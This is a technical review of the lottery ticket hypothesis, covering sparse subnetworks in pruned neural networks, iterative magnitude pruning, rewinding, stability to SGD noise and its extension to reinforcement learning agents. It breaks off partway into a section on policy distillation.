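# The lottery ticket hypothesis, from supervised learning to policy distillation and off-policy reinforcement learning

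## What the lottery ticket hypothesis claims

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large neural network with random starting values contains a much smaller network that would reach the same accuracy if trained alone from those same starting values. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed the idea in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* and tested it on small image classifiers. The name comes from their comparison of training an oversized network to buying many lottery tickets. The large network contains a vast number of smaller ones, which improves the odds that at least one has lucky starting values.

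### Weights, masks and pruning

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Each weight belongs to one connection between two neurons. Much of this research began on LeNet-300-100, a small classifier of handwritten digits. It takes the 784 pixels of an image, passes them through layers of 300 and 100 neurons and produces ten outputs, one per digit. It has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights.

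Before training, the weights are set to random values, called the initial weights. In their first digit experiments, Frankle and Carbin drew them from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The randomness matters because neurons in a layer that started with identical weights would receive identical updates and never learn different jobs.

Training then changes the weights by gradient descent. The network makes predictions on some examples, and a number called the loss measures how wrong they are. Gradient descent uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then moves every weight a small step in that direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step. The digit classifier was trained for 50,000 steps, with 100 images in each batch.

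Pruning means removing connections from a network, usually after training. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, since a weight close to zero usually adds little to a sum. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that trained weights usually form a bell curve around zero, so this rule can remove a large share of them. It takes little compute because it needs no data, but it is a little crude because a small weight on a large input can still matter.

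A mask records the result. It is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight, and multiplying weights by mask entry by entry gives the pruned network. If four weights are 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.01 and the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0, the pruned weights are 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0, and the two zeros stay at zero through any later training. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, here 50%. A network at 90% sparsity keeps a tenth of its weights, and a dense network keeps all of them. (Some papers give the share that remains instead, which makes their figures look reversed.)

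Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, turned this into a three-step method: train the network, prune the small weights, and retrain the remaining ones. On AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, the method left 6.7 million, a sparsity of 89%, and the error rate went from 42.78% to 42.77%. When they skipped the retraining, they could remove only about half of the connections before accuracy fell. They wanted to save energy, since fetching a number from a device's main memory uses hundreds of times more energy than adding two numbers.

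### Why pruned networks seemed untrainable

Pruning can cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy, which raises the question of why one shouldn't train the smaller network from the start. Before 2018, the usual answer was that a small network could represent the solution but could not find it by training.

Han and colleagues advised practitioners to keep the trained values of the surviving weights when retraining, because gradient descent finds a good solution when the network is first trained but not after some layers are given new random values. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) reported that pruned image classifiers did worse when trained from scratch than when retrained from their inherited weights, and suggested that networks with little capacity may simply be hard to train. *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018)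 reported that a pruned ResNet-56 had an error of 6.94% with inherited weights and 8.69% from scratch. For a pruned VGG-16 the gap was much smaller, 6.60% against 6.88%. There was therefore some evidence, though not much, for the belief that pruned networks do worse when trained from scratch.

A toy problem shows the effect more starkly. The XOR function has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network with two neurons in its middle layer can represent XOR. Frankle and Carbin trained 1,000 such networks from random starts, and only 17.6% reached zero loss. With ten neurons in the middle layer, 92.9% did. The eight extra neurons aren't needed to represent XOR, but they make training much more likely to succeed.

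Researchers have disagreed about whether pruned networks really train badly from scratch. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) found that pruned versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 almost always did better starting from new random weights than from weights inherited from the trained network. Experiments in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) mostly showed the opposite, with inherited weights clearly ahead on ImageNet. Both papers compared inherited weights with new random ones, whereas Frankle and Carbin reset each surviving connection to the random value it had before training.

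### The formal statement

A network with weights θ produces output f(x; θ) on input x, and θ₀ denotes its initial weights. When the dense network is trained with SGD, it reaches its lowest loss on validation data (examples held back from training) at some iteration j, with test accuracy a.

Now pick a mask m and start again from m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Every surviving weight has its original random value and every other weight is zero. Train this network, f(x; m ⊙ θ), on the same data with the mask fixed. It reaches its lowest validation loss at iteration j′, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that, for a dense, randomly initialised feed-forward network, there exists a mask m for which three things hold:

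- j′ ≤ j (commensurate training time)
- a′ ≥ a (commensurate accuracy)
- ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ| (fewer parameters)

The first condition is that the sparse network needs no more training steps than the dense one, not counting the work of finding the mask. The second is that it is at least as accurate as the dense network on new data. The third is that it is far smaller, where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the number of weights in the dense network. Without this third condition the hypothesis would be trivially true, because a mask of all ones satisfies the other two. The symbol ≪ has no exact threshold, so how small the sparse network must be is a matter of judgement.

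A mask that meets all three conditions, together with the initial weights it keeps, is a winning ticket. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, write it as the pair (θ₀, m) of initial weights and mask. The same mask applied to newly drawn random weights is a different network, which the hypothesis does not cover. In the XOR case, Frankle and Carbin cut ten-neuron networks down to two neurons and restored the remaining weights to their original values. After this, 79.4% of the 1,000 trials ended at zero loss, compared with 17.6% for two-neuron networks with an ordinary random start.

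The hypothesis claims only that a winning ticket exists, which can be a weak claim. LeNet-300-100 has 2 to the power 266,200 possible masks, and the hypothesis does not specify how to choose one. Frankle and Carbin chose theirs by training the dense network first and seeing which weights ended up large, so their tickets did not save any training. A network can also have more than one winning ticket. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) found a different ticket after each training run and concluded that a network contains a distribution of capable subnetworks.

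The literal statement is less well supported for larger networks. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), nobody has shown that subnetworks able to match the dense network exist in general at random initialisation, but researchers have found them after brief dense training. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the project page from Frankle and Carbin's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, likewise places these subnetworks at initialisation in small networks and early in training in larger ones.

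### The hypothesis, the conjecture and the strong version

People use the name "lottery ticket hypothesis" for at least three claims, and often cite evidence for one as if it proved another. The hypothesis itself, as stated above, is that a subnetwork exists that trains well on its own.

Frankle and Carbin's conjecture is that, when a dense network is trained, SGD "seeks out and trains a well-initialized subnetwork", and that larger networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. In the published paper they added that they had not shown this empirically. The first version of the paper, in 2018, caused some of the later confusion because it included the conjecture in the definition of the hypothesis, saying that a network trains successfully because one of its subnetworks had a lucky initialization. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (Yu, Edunov and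 colleagues, 2019), the first test on reinforcement learning agents, opens its abstract with this causal claim and calls it the hypothesis. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (April 2026) still describes the full network as a search space in which training identifies the tickets, without saying that this is conjecture.

The strong version drops weight training altogether. It began with *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019), which found masks that gave networks with untrained weights 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would give about 10% on either. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) then gave a proof that a sufficiently oversized random network contains a subnetwork that competes with a trained network without any weight training.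 Later proofs reduced the required oversizing to roughly twice the depth and a logarithmic factor in width. More recently, *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) reported 96% on handwritten digits with a 45%-sparse mask over frozen random weights, about a point below the same network trained normally.

Despite its name, the strong version does not imply the other two. Its proofs concern a random network that is larger than the target it imitates, so they do not guarantee that the subnetwork matches what the random network would have achieved with training. Finding the mask is also a large optimisation problem. Tsayag and Lindenbaum optimised theirs for 100 epochs, or passes through the data.

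The hypothesis does not establish the conjecture either. Researchers train a dense network, derive a mask from it, and then train a second time with only the surviving weights. The second run shows what the subnetwork can do alone, but not what it was doing during the first run, when every other connection was present. Daniel Filan made this point in a comment on johnswentworth's *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), adding that the same weights need not end up with the same values in the two runs.

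John Wentworth, who wrote the post, went further. He argued that deleting most of a neuron's inputs changes what the neuron computes. A subnetwork that recognises dogs once the rest of the network is deleted may contain no neuron that responds to dogs while everything is still connected, in which case gradient descent has nothing to strengthen. On this view, choosing the mask is itself a way of training, rather than a way of uncovering a circuit that already worked. A toy experiment in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) is consistent with this view. A mask that kept the largest 25% of the trained weights, applied to the untrained network, created many useful features just by deleting connections. Training the remaining weights then raised accuracy from 0.856 to 0.963.

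Another commenter, Vaniver, defended the conjecture by pointing out that each connection belongs to many subnetworks at once, so its gradient might reflect how much it helps the good subnetworks relative to the bad ones. This kind of selection would not need any neuron to work properly from the start. The proposed mechanism seems possible to me in principle, but the few measurements do not support it much.

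It is possible in principle, but it is an intuition about mechanism that no measurement supports. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) found evidence against it. Tickets from a ResNet-20 image classifier did not seem to follow the training path of the dense network they came from, although they ended in a similar region of low loss.

Mathematical work on very small networks can follow the dense network's own training, which is what the conjecture is about. The results are mixed. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a two-layer network that learns to add numbers on a clock face. Several frequencies compete inside each neuron, and they proved that the initial weights determine which one wins. This is a lottery among features within a neuron, and no sparse subnetwork emerges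 as the winner. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, trained a two-layer network on a simple linear function from very small initial weights. They proved that SGD aligns *every* neuron with the target. The initial weights determine how much each neuron contributes, but no lucky subset learns the function alone.

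*Exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, a review on the Alignment Forum, sensibly concludes that the evidence for the hypothesis is fairly uncontroversial but the truth of the conjecture is still unclear. It proposes testing the conjecture by comparing masks taken from a trained dense network with masks found without training any weights. If the two were nearly identical, that would be strong evidence for the conjecture.

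The experiments on reinforcement learning agents test the hypothesis itself. Researchers train sparse networks alone and compare the results, but a success would not be evidence for the conjecture.

### How an agent differs from an image classifier

An image classifier learns from a fixed set of labeled pictures, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns by acting. At every step, the agent receives a state, a description of its situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a number, and a new state. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise, the state consists of the position and speed of a cart and of a pole balanced on it. The agent pushes the cart left or right and earns reward for as long as the pole stays up.

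The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network supplies the policy, either directly or by estimating the future reward each action would bring. The return is the total reward over an episode (one game or attempt), though many methods give later rewards less weight. Training aims for a policy with a high average return.

No one tells the agent which action was correct. A reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, and the learning method has to identify that action. The agent also has to explore by sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best, so that it can discover better ones.

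The training data also depend on the agent, whereas a classifier's batches all come from the same dataset. In Cart-Pole, a clumsy policy produces many examples of falling poles and a skilled one produces almost none. Every change to the weights changes the policy, which changes the states the agent visits and the data it trains on next. Some methods reduce this effect by also training on data from earlier policies, but the mixture still shifts as the agent improves.

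The three conditions carry over to reinforcement learning with small changes. Return replaces accuracy, and environment steps replace training iterations. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) train each agent for a set number of environment steps, keep the best version from training, and measure its average return over a set of test episodes. Yu and colleagues set a weaker requirement, that a ticket beat a random sparse network of the same size rather than match the dense network.

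Magnitude pruning judges weights only by their values at the end of training. This is fairly safe for a classifier, because its task stays the same throughout training. Some weights might help a classifier reach its solution and then shrink, but the successes with image classifiers suggest that networks can do without them. The concern is greater for a reinforcement learning agent, which early in training has to cope with situations that only a bad policy gets into and find out what the environment rewards. Vischer and colleagues raise the possibility that a weight that is small at the end of training may have been needed earlier, while the agent was still exploring. Pruning would delete that weight, and the sparse agent would then have to explore from the beginning without it.

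## How winning tickets are found and when a network counts as one

Frankle and Carbin find winning tickets with iterative magnitude pruning, which repeats a cycle of training, pruning and resetting. Most of the evidence for and against the hypothesis comes from this procedure.

### Iterative magnitude pruning step by step

1. Draw the random initial weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
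3. Set the mask to zero for the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values in θ₀ and return to step 2 with the sparse network.

The researcher stops pruning at the target sparsity. The mask and the reset weights are then only a candidate winning ticket, and one more training run tests whether they match the dense network's performance.

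A network with five weights might start at 0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.3 and end training at 0.9, −0.05, 0.6, −0.7 and 0.2. The second weight now has the smallest absolute value, so it is removed, and the other four return to their starting values of 0.4, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.3. The third weight survives even though it started smallest, because training made it large. After a second round of training, the four remaining weights might end at 1.1, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.35. The original fourth weight, now −0.1, is removed even though it was the second largest after the first round, because the remaining weights trained differently with one connection missing.

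Each round removes 20% of the weights that remain, not 20% of the original number, so n rounds leave a share of 0.8ⁿ. For LeNet-300-100, with its 266,200 weights, that gives:

| Rounds | Share of weights left | Weights left | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 266,200 | 0% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 136,294 | 48.8% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 55,826 | 79.0% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 9,366 | 96.5% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 3,069 | 98.8% |

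Frankle and Carbin pruned the output layer at half the rate of the other layers, so slightly more weights remained than under a uniform rate, with 51.3% left after 3 rounds, 21.1% after 7 and 3.6% after 15.

### One-shot, layer-wise and global pruning

In one-shot pruning, the researcher trains the dense network once, removes enough weights to reach the target sparsity, say 90%, and resets the rest. This takes much less compute than pruning in repeated rounds, but it selects weights by their values in a network that still had all its connections. According to a 2022 explanation reported by Liu and colleagues, repeated rounds do better because retraining produces new small weights, which the next round can remove.

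On LeNet, the difference in accuracy between one-shot and iterative pruning was modest. One-shot tickets were more accurate than the dense network with as little as 5.17% of the weights left, while iterative tickets matched or exceeded its accuracy down to 3.6%. The gap in learning speed was wider, with one-shot tickets learning faster than the dense network only down to 17.6%.

In later tests, the better method depended on the network and the dataset. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, compared iterative and one-shot pruning on several image classifiers. On small datasets, iterative pruning was better for networks with residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, but it had no advantage for networks without them. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet datasets, one-shot pruning did better for every residual network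 they tried.

A second choice is where to apply the 20%. Layer-wise pruning removes the same share from every layer, and global pruning ranks all the weights together and removes the smallest. Frankle and Carbin used the layer-wise rule for small networks but switched to global pruning for deeper ones, whose layers differ greatly in size. In the image classifier VGG-19, the first layer has 1,728 weights and the last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. After 20 layer-wise rounds the first layer would have about 20 weights left, fewer than one for each of its 64 filters, and almost nothing about the image could reach the later layers. Global pruning avoids this because it can leave a small layer nearly intact.

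### What a search costs

A search of n rounds takes n training runs to produce the mask and one more to train the ticket. If each round prunes 20% of the remaining weights, reaching 90% sparsity takes 11 rounds, since ten leave 10.7% of the weights. Ma and colleagues put this at 1,760 epochs, assuming 160 epochs per run. Experiments also repeat the search, because a single good result could be due to chance. Five trials of a 15-round search take 80 training runs, including the final training of each ticket.

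Frankle and Carbin gave this computing demand as their reason for not trying ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. The later, sparser rounds are not much faster in practice, because unstructured masks leave zeros scattered through the weight matrices, and common software and hardware cannot take much advantage of them.

### The 2018 results on small classifiers

Frankle and Carbin began with LeNet on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and averaged their results over five trials. They measured learning speed by the step at which validation loss was lowest, which is where an early-stopping rule would end training.

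The network learned faster with 51.3% of its weights than with all of them, and faster still with 21.1%, when it reached its early-stopping point 38% sooner than the dense network. Test accuracy peaked with 13.5% of the weights left, at a little over 0.3 percentage points above the dense network's. Further pruning undid these gains, and with 3.6% of the weights left, learning speed and accuracy were back at the dense network's level. When Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random weights, the networks learned more slowly the more they were pruned.

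They then moved to CIFAR-10 and three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 have two, four and six convolutional layers, followed by ordinary fully connected ones. The gains were larger here:

| Network | Weights | Fastest learning, compared with dense | Largest accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times faster, with 8.8% left | 3.4 points, with 4.6% left |
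| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times faster, with 9.2% left | 3.5 points, with 11.1% left |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times faster, with 15.1% left | 3.3 points, with 26.4% left |

All three stayed above the dense network's accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights remained.

Gains of over three points suggest that the dense networks were overfitting, or fitting the training images better than new ones, and that pruning might have helped mainly by limiting this. Frankle and Carbin repeated the experiment with dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random neurons during training. Dropout improved the dense networks by 2.1 to 3.0 points, and pruning then added another 2.3 to 4.7 points at best, depending on the network. Overfitting in the dense networks therefore can't fully explain the gains from pruning. For these small networks on easy datasets, the evidence fits all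 three conditions of the hypothesis.

### Trouble with larger networks

The results changed when Frankle and Carbin tried networks closer to those used in practice, VGG-19 with 20 million weights and a residual network with 271,000. (They called the second one ResNet-18, but it was the much smaller ResNet-20, a mistake that still causes confusion.) The results depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

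At the usual starting learning rate of 0.1, iterative pruning found no winning tickets in VGG-19, and the pruned networks did no better than networks with the same masks and new random weights. At a rate of 0.01, subnetworks with at least 3.5% of the weights came within one percentage point of the dense network's accuracy, but Frankle and Carbin did not count them as winning tickets because they did not match it. Tickets appeared only with warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero. With 10,000 steps of warmup to a rate of 0.1, VGG-19 had winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights.

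Winning tickets were harder to find in ResNet-20. Its best tickets at the low learning rate reached 89.5% accuracy, while the dense network reached 90.5% at the high rate. Warmup to a learning rate of 0.03 closed that gap, with 27.1% of the weights left. None of the settings tested produced a winning ticket at a rate of 0.1.

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* made the same point at about the same time. One of its experiments pruned a ResNet-50 to 80% sparsity in one shot and tested it on CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the ticket reached 90.92% accuracy, close to the dense network's 91.06%, while the same mask with new random weights reached 89.71%. With a rate of 0.1, all three networks did better, but the difference between the ticket (91.83%) and the new random weights (91.69%) was within the noise, and the dense network reached 93.48%. The randomly reinitialized network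 trained at 0.1 also beat the ticket trained at 0.01.

Frankle and Carbin agreed that VGG-19 can lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new random values. They argued that the initial weights start to matter beyond that point, citing their VGG-19 tickets at up to 98.5% sparsity. That is a fair reply for VGG-19, but those tickets needed warmup, and it doesn't explain why the method depends so heavily on the learning rate.

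### Rewinding to an early point in training

*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) proposed resetting weights to their values from early in training rather than to their initial values. This method, called rewinding, saves a copy of the weights after a small number of training steps k, and each pruning round resets the surviving weights to that copy. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, so k = 0 gives the original method.

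Suppose a dense network reaches accuracy a* in T* steps, and let W_k be its weights at step k. Under the revised hypothesis, there exist a step k much smaller than T* and a mask m that keeps only a small fraction of the weights, such that m ⊙ W_k trains to at least accuracy a* in at most T* − k further steps.

A very small k was often enough. In VGG-19, rewinding to step 100 out of about 112,000 gave subnetworks that beat the dense network at the standard learning rate without warmup. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 lost no accuracy with 70% of its weights removed when rewound to 4.4% of the way through training. The same was true of Inception-v3 with 70% removed and rewinding to 3.5%, and of Squeezenet with 50% removed and rewinding to 6.6%.

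Rewinding restored the empirical result but weakened the claim. The original hypothesis was about lucky random initial weights, but by step k the dense network has already begun to learn with all its connections present. The revised claim therefore no longer implies that one could, even in principle, prune before any training. It is also vague, since it requires only that k be "much smaller" than the total number of training steps. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* rewinds ResNet-50 to epoch 18 of 90, a fifth of the way through training.

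### Why rewinding helps: stability to SGD noise

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) examines why some networks need rewinding and others don't. It explains the difference in terms of SGD noise, the randomness in training after the initial weights are set. This noise comes from the order of the training images and the random flips and crops applied to them.

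Their test, instability analysis, measures whether this noise changes where training ends up. They train a network for k steps and make two copies. Each copy finishes training with its own random order of images, which gives two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂. They then walk in a straight line from one to the other, a technique called linear interpolation. If a weight is 0.2 in one copy and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 at the halfway point, and every other weight moves in the same way. At each of 30 points along the line they measure the error of the resulting network. Written out, with 𝓔 for the error rate and α running from 0 to 1:

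instability = max over α of 𝓔(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½(𝓔(W₁) + 𝓔(W₂))

If both copies have an error of 8% and the worst network on the line between their weights has 30%, the instability is 22 percentage points. A network counted as stable when its instability was below two points. Error stays low along the whole line between a stable network's two copies, but rises partway along it if the network is unstable.

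Among the dense networks, only LeNet was stable from the start. For the others, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. They all became stable later, VGG-16 after 1.5% of training, ResNet-20 after about 3%, Inception-v3 after 16%, and ResNet-50 after 20%.

They then applied the same analysis to pruned networks, at very high sparsities. This table gives the test accuracy after resetting to the initial weights, along with two random controls of the same size:

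| Network | Dense | Pruned, initial weights | Same mask, new random weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| VGG-16 with warmup, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |

Only the pruned networks that matched their dense originals, LeNet and VGG-16 with warmup, were stable to SGD noise. Warmup, which had been found by trial and error in 2018, also made the subnetworks stable.

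Rewinding had the same effect. Pruned VGG-16 became stable when rewound to about 1.6% of the way through training, ResNet-20 to 0.8%, ResNet-50 to 5.5% and Inception-v3 to 3.5%. They began to match the dense networks at about the same points. The sparse networks generally became stable earlier than the dense ones, and ResNet-50 did so at epoch 5 instead of epoch 18.

A pattern across a handful of networks can't show that stability causes the match, since an easier training problem might produce both. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, came closer to a causal test by changing the training method. With a method that was stable in this sense, they could reset large networks to their initial weights. They also found that tickets retrain to the same regions of low error that the dense network had reached. From this they concluded that iterative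 pruning could not have found the existing tickets without first training the dense network. If they are right, a ticket's success depends less on lucky initial weights than on its ability to return to a solution the dense network has already found.

### Three tests for one name

The word "ticket" now covers networks that pass different tests. The original and strictest test requires a sparse network trained from its initial weights to match the dense network. Another requires it only to beat a random sparse network of the same size, and the gap in performance between the two networks is the lottery ticket effect. A third requires it to match the dense network after rewinding. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues stopped calling networks that pass this third test winning tickets and called them "matching" instead, because they no longer start from random weights.

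Whether a pruned network counts as a winning ticket can depend on the test. In an invented example, a dense classifier reaches 93.0% accuracy, and a difference of up to 0.5 points counts as a match. At 95% sparsity, the pruned network reaches 91.0% from its initial weights and 92.8% from rewound weights, and a random sparse network reaches 88.0%. The pruned network beats the random one from either starting point but matches the dense one only from rewound weights.

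| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the dense network from its initial weights | 91.0 against 93.0 | Fails |
| Beats a random sparse network | 91.0 against 88.0 | Passes |
| Matches the dense network after rewinding | 92.8 against 93.0 | Passes |

Without making any arithmetic mistakes, one researcher could conclude from these runs that the hypothesis had failed, and another that the network contains lottery tickets.

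When a network is large for its task, even a randomly masked version can match the dense network, so a match doesn't show that a ticket is special. Frankle and colleagues call the sparsities where this happens trivial. They extended to about 83% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but only to 20% for ResNet-20. Between 20% and 86.6% sparsity, only the networks from iterative pruning could match the dense ResNet-20, and above 86.6% none did.

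Whether a pruned network passes the second test can depend on which random network is the control. In the VGG-16 row of the table above, the pruned network beats a random mask by 1.5 points but trails its own mask with new random weights by 0.1. A paper that reported only the first control would find a lottery ticket effect that the second control does not show.

The first test is also easier to pass when the dense network is undertrained, which is the main complaint of Ma and colleagues. They retrained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate. With the 78 epochs that they attribute to the 2018 experiments, the dense network scored 88.0% and the ticket 87.1%, which is arguably close enough to count as a match. With 160 epochs, the scores were 89.6% and 87.4%, and the ticket no longer matched. With 160 epochs and a higher learning rate, the dense network reached 92.3%.

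Their stricter definition therefore sets three conditions. The ticket must beat the same mask with new random weights by more than 0.5 points, whatever learning rate the random version uses. It must clearly beat a small dense network with the same number of weights. It must also come within 0.5 points of the dense network trained with its best recipe on CIFAR-10, within 1 point on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and within 1.5 points on ImageNet. They call a network that meets all three conditions a "jackpot" ticket. One that matches only a dense network trained at the same, possibly poor, learning rate gets a "secondary prize".

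Ma and colleagues found no clear jackpot tickets in any network they tested, though a MobileNet at 83.2% sparsity was borderline. Secondary prizes were common on small datasets but absent on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. This is strong evidence against the original claim for ordinary image classifiers, at least with the search methods of 2021. Better tickets may still exist that iterative pruning cannot find. The results also don't count against rewinding, which Ma and colleagues treated as a separate technique and found consistently helpful.

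Thresholds vary between papers too. Frankle and colleagues allowed an accuracy drop of 0.2 points in 2020, while Ma and colleagues allowed 0.5. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes work on models that combine images and text, in which "relaxed" winning tickets at 50% to 70% sparsity had to keep only 99% of the dense model's accuracy.

The distinction between beating a random sparse network and matching the dense one matters even more for reinforcement learning agents, because their scores can differ much more. If a dense agent earns 100 points per episode, a ticket 40 and a random sparse network 10, the lottery ticket effect is a large 30 points, but the ticket is still a poor agent. Yu and colleagues used rewinding in their tests on agents, so their results rest on weaker requirements for both performance and starting weights.

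### Where the idea stands

The hypothesis has influenced research much more than practice. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) cite it as one of three striking effects that practitioners rarely encounter. The usual search doesn't reduce training, so a practical method would have to identify tickets before training. Attempts at this have made limited progress, and it isn't clear that current hardware could take advantage of such tickets.

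They also report that in 2023 Frankle himself advised against treating lottery tickets as a field of research. He no longer found the problem the most interesting one available, though he thought the paper still had lessons for how to do science. Jeffares and van der Schaar agree that the idea was indirectly useful, and credit it with shaping work on pruning and on methods that fine-tune only a small part of a model.

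They also write that the evidence strongly indicates that the hypothesis holds broadly. That seems too generous, because part of the evidence they cite is a proof of the strong version, which concerns networks whose weights are never trained, and the tests on larger classifiers mostly support the version with rewinding.

Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found matching tickets in Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. The tickets got worse at very high sparsity, as they do in ordinary networks. Much of the other recent work tries to reduce the computation needed to find tickets.

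Concrete Ticket Search, from December 2025, replaces the repeated rounds of pruning with a single search. It trains the dense network briefly, freezes the weights and then learns a probability of keeping each connection. One version uses a distillation loss, which trains the sparse network to reproduce the dense network's outputs. On ResNet-20 at 98.6% sparsity, searching and training took 320 epochs and gave 80.3% accuracy. Iterative pruning with rewinding took 3,058 epochs, or about 19 ordinary training runs, and gave 80.9%.

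At 99.3% sparsity, the new method was faster than rewinding and more accurate, with 74.0% against 68.3%, but both were far below the dense ResNet-20's 92.1%. At more useful sparsities, rewinding was more accurate. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 90% of its weights removed reached 66.3% with the new method and 71.3% with rewinding, while the dense network scored 74.8%. Arora and Teuscher, who invented the method, acknowledge that it cannot equal rewinding at the sparsities where rewinding loses no accuracy, so it is not yet a faster way to find a sparse network that matches the dense one.

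Other methods prune during a single training run. In *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026) raise the sparsity a little after every epoch and never restore a pruned connection. If the target is 72.9% sparsity after 200 epochs, the network is about half that sparse at epoch 100. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of their ResNet-18 stayed within 0.1 points of the dense version's at sparsities from 70% to 85%.

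Their headline comparison, 95.12% against 90.5% for the lottery ticket method, is less convincing because the 90.5% comes from the 2018 network that was mislabelled ResNet-18. That network had 271,000 weights, while a standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million, so the gap probably reflects network size more than pruning quality. Their method also never resets the weights, so it can produce a good sparse network but doesn't test whether that network could have trained alone.

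Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026) note in *One Loop, Two Gains* that iterative pruning has mostly been used as an analysis tool because it takes so much computation. They apply it to active learning, which already requires repeated training. In each cycle, the model selects the unlabelled examples it would learn most from, people label them, and the model trains again from scratch on the larger dataset. Adding one pruning step to each cycle takes almost no extra computation. On image classification tasks, the sparse models matched their dense counterparts at up to 95% sparsity. These models are not quite winning tickets in the original sense, because each one gets a short round of further training after its last pruning step instead of starting over.

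A mask frozen early on gradually became a worse fit as the dataset grew. The revised method therefore switches some removed connections back on at random before each training run, and prunes again afterwards to select which connections to keep.

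## Supervised policy distillation as a test of the hypothesis

A reinforcement learning agent's data change as it learns, so a mask that suits the trained agent may work poorly early in training. Policy distillation removes this problem. A trained agent, the expert, performs the task, and a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the expert's outputs. The student learns to control an agent, but from examples with known answers, much as an image classifier does. Researchers can therefore check whether networks that control agents contain winning tickets before adding the difficulties of learning from reward.

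### How policy distillation works

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Policy Distillation* (2015), using agents that play Atari video games. Their experts were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which take the last few screen images as input and output a Q-value for each possible action. The Q-value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now, with later rewards counting for less. The agent normally picks the action with the highest Q-value.

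For each game, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a DQN by reinforcement learning and freeze its weights.
2. Let it play, with 5% of its actions chosen at random so that the games vary.
3. Store each input together with the expert's Q-values for it, in a memory that holds ten hours of play, or 540,000 decisions.
4. After every new hour of play, give the student 10,000 training updates on batches from the memory.

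Each student trained on 500 hours of the expert's play, less than half as much as the expert needed for its own training. The students received no rewards and chose no actions during training.

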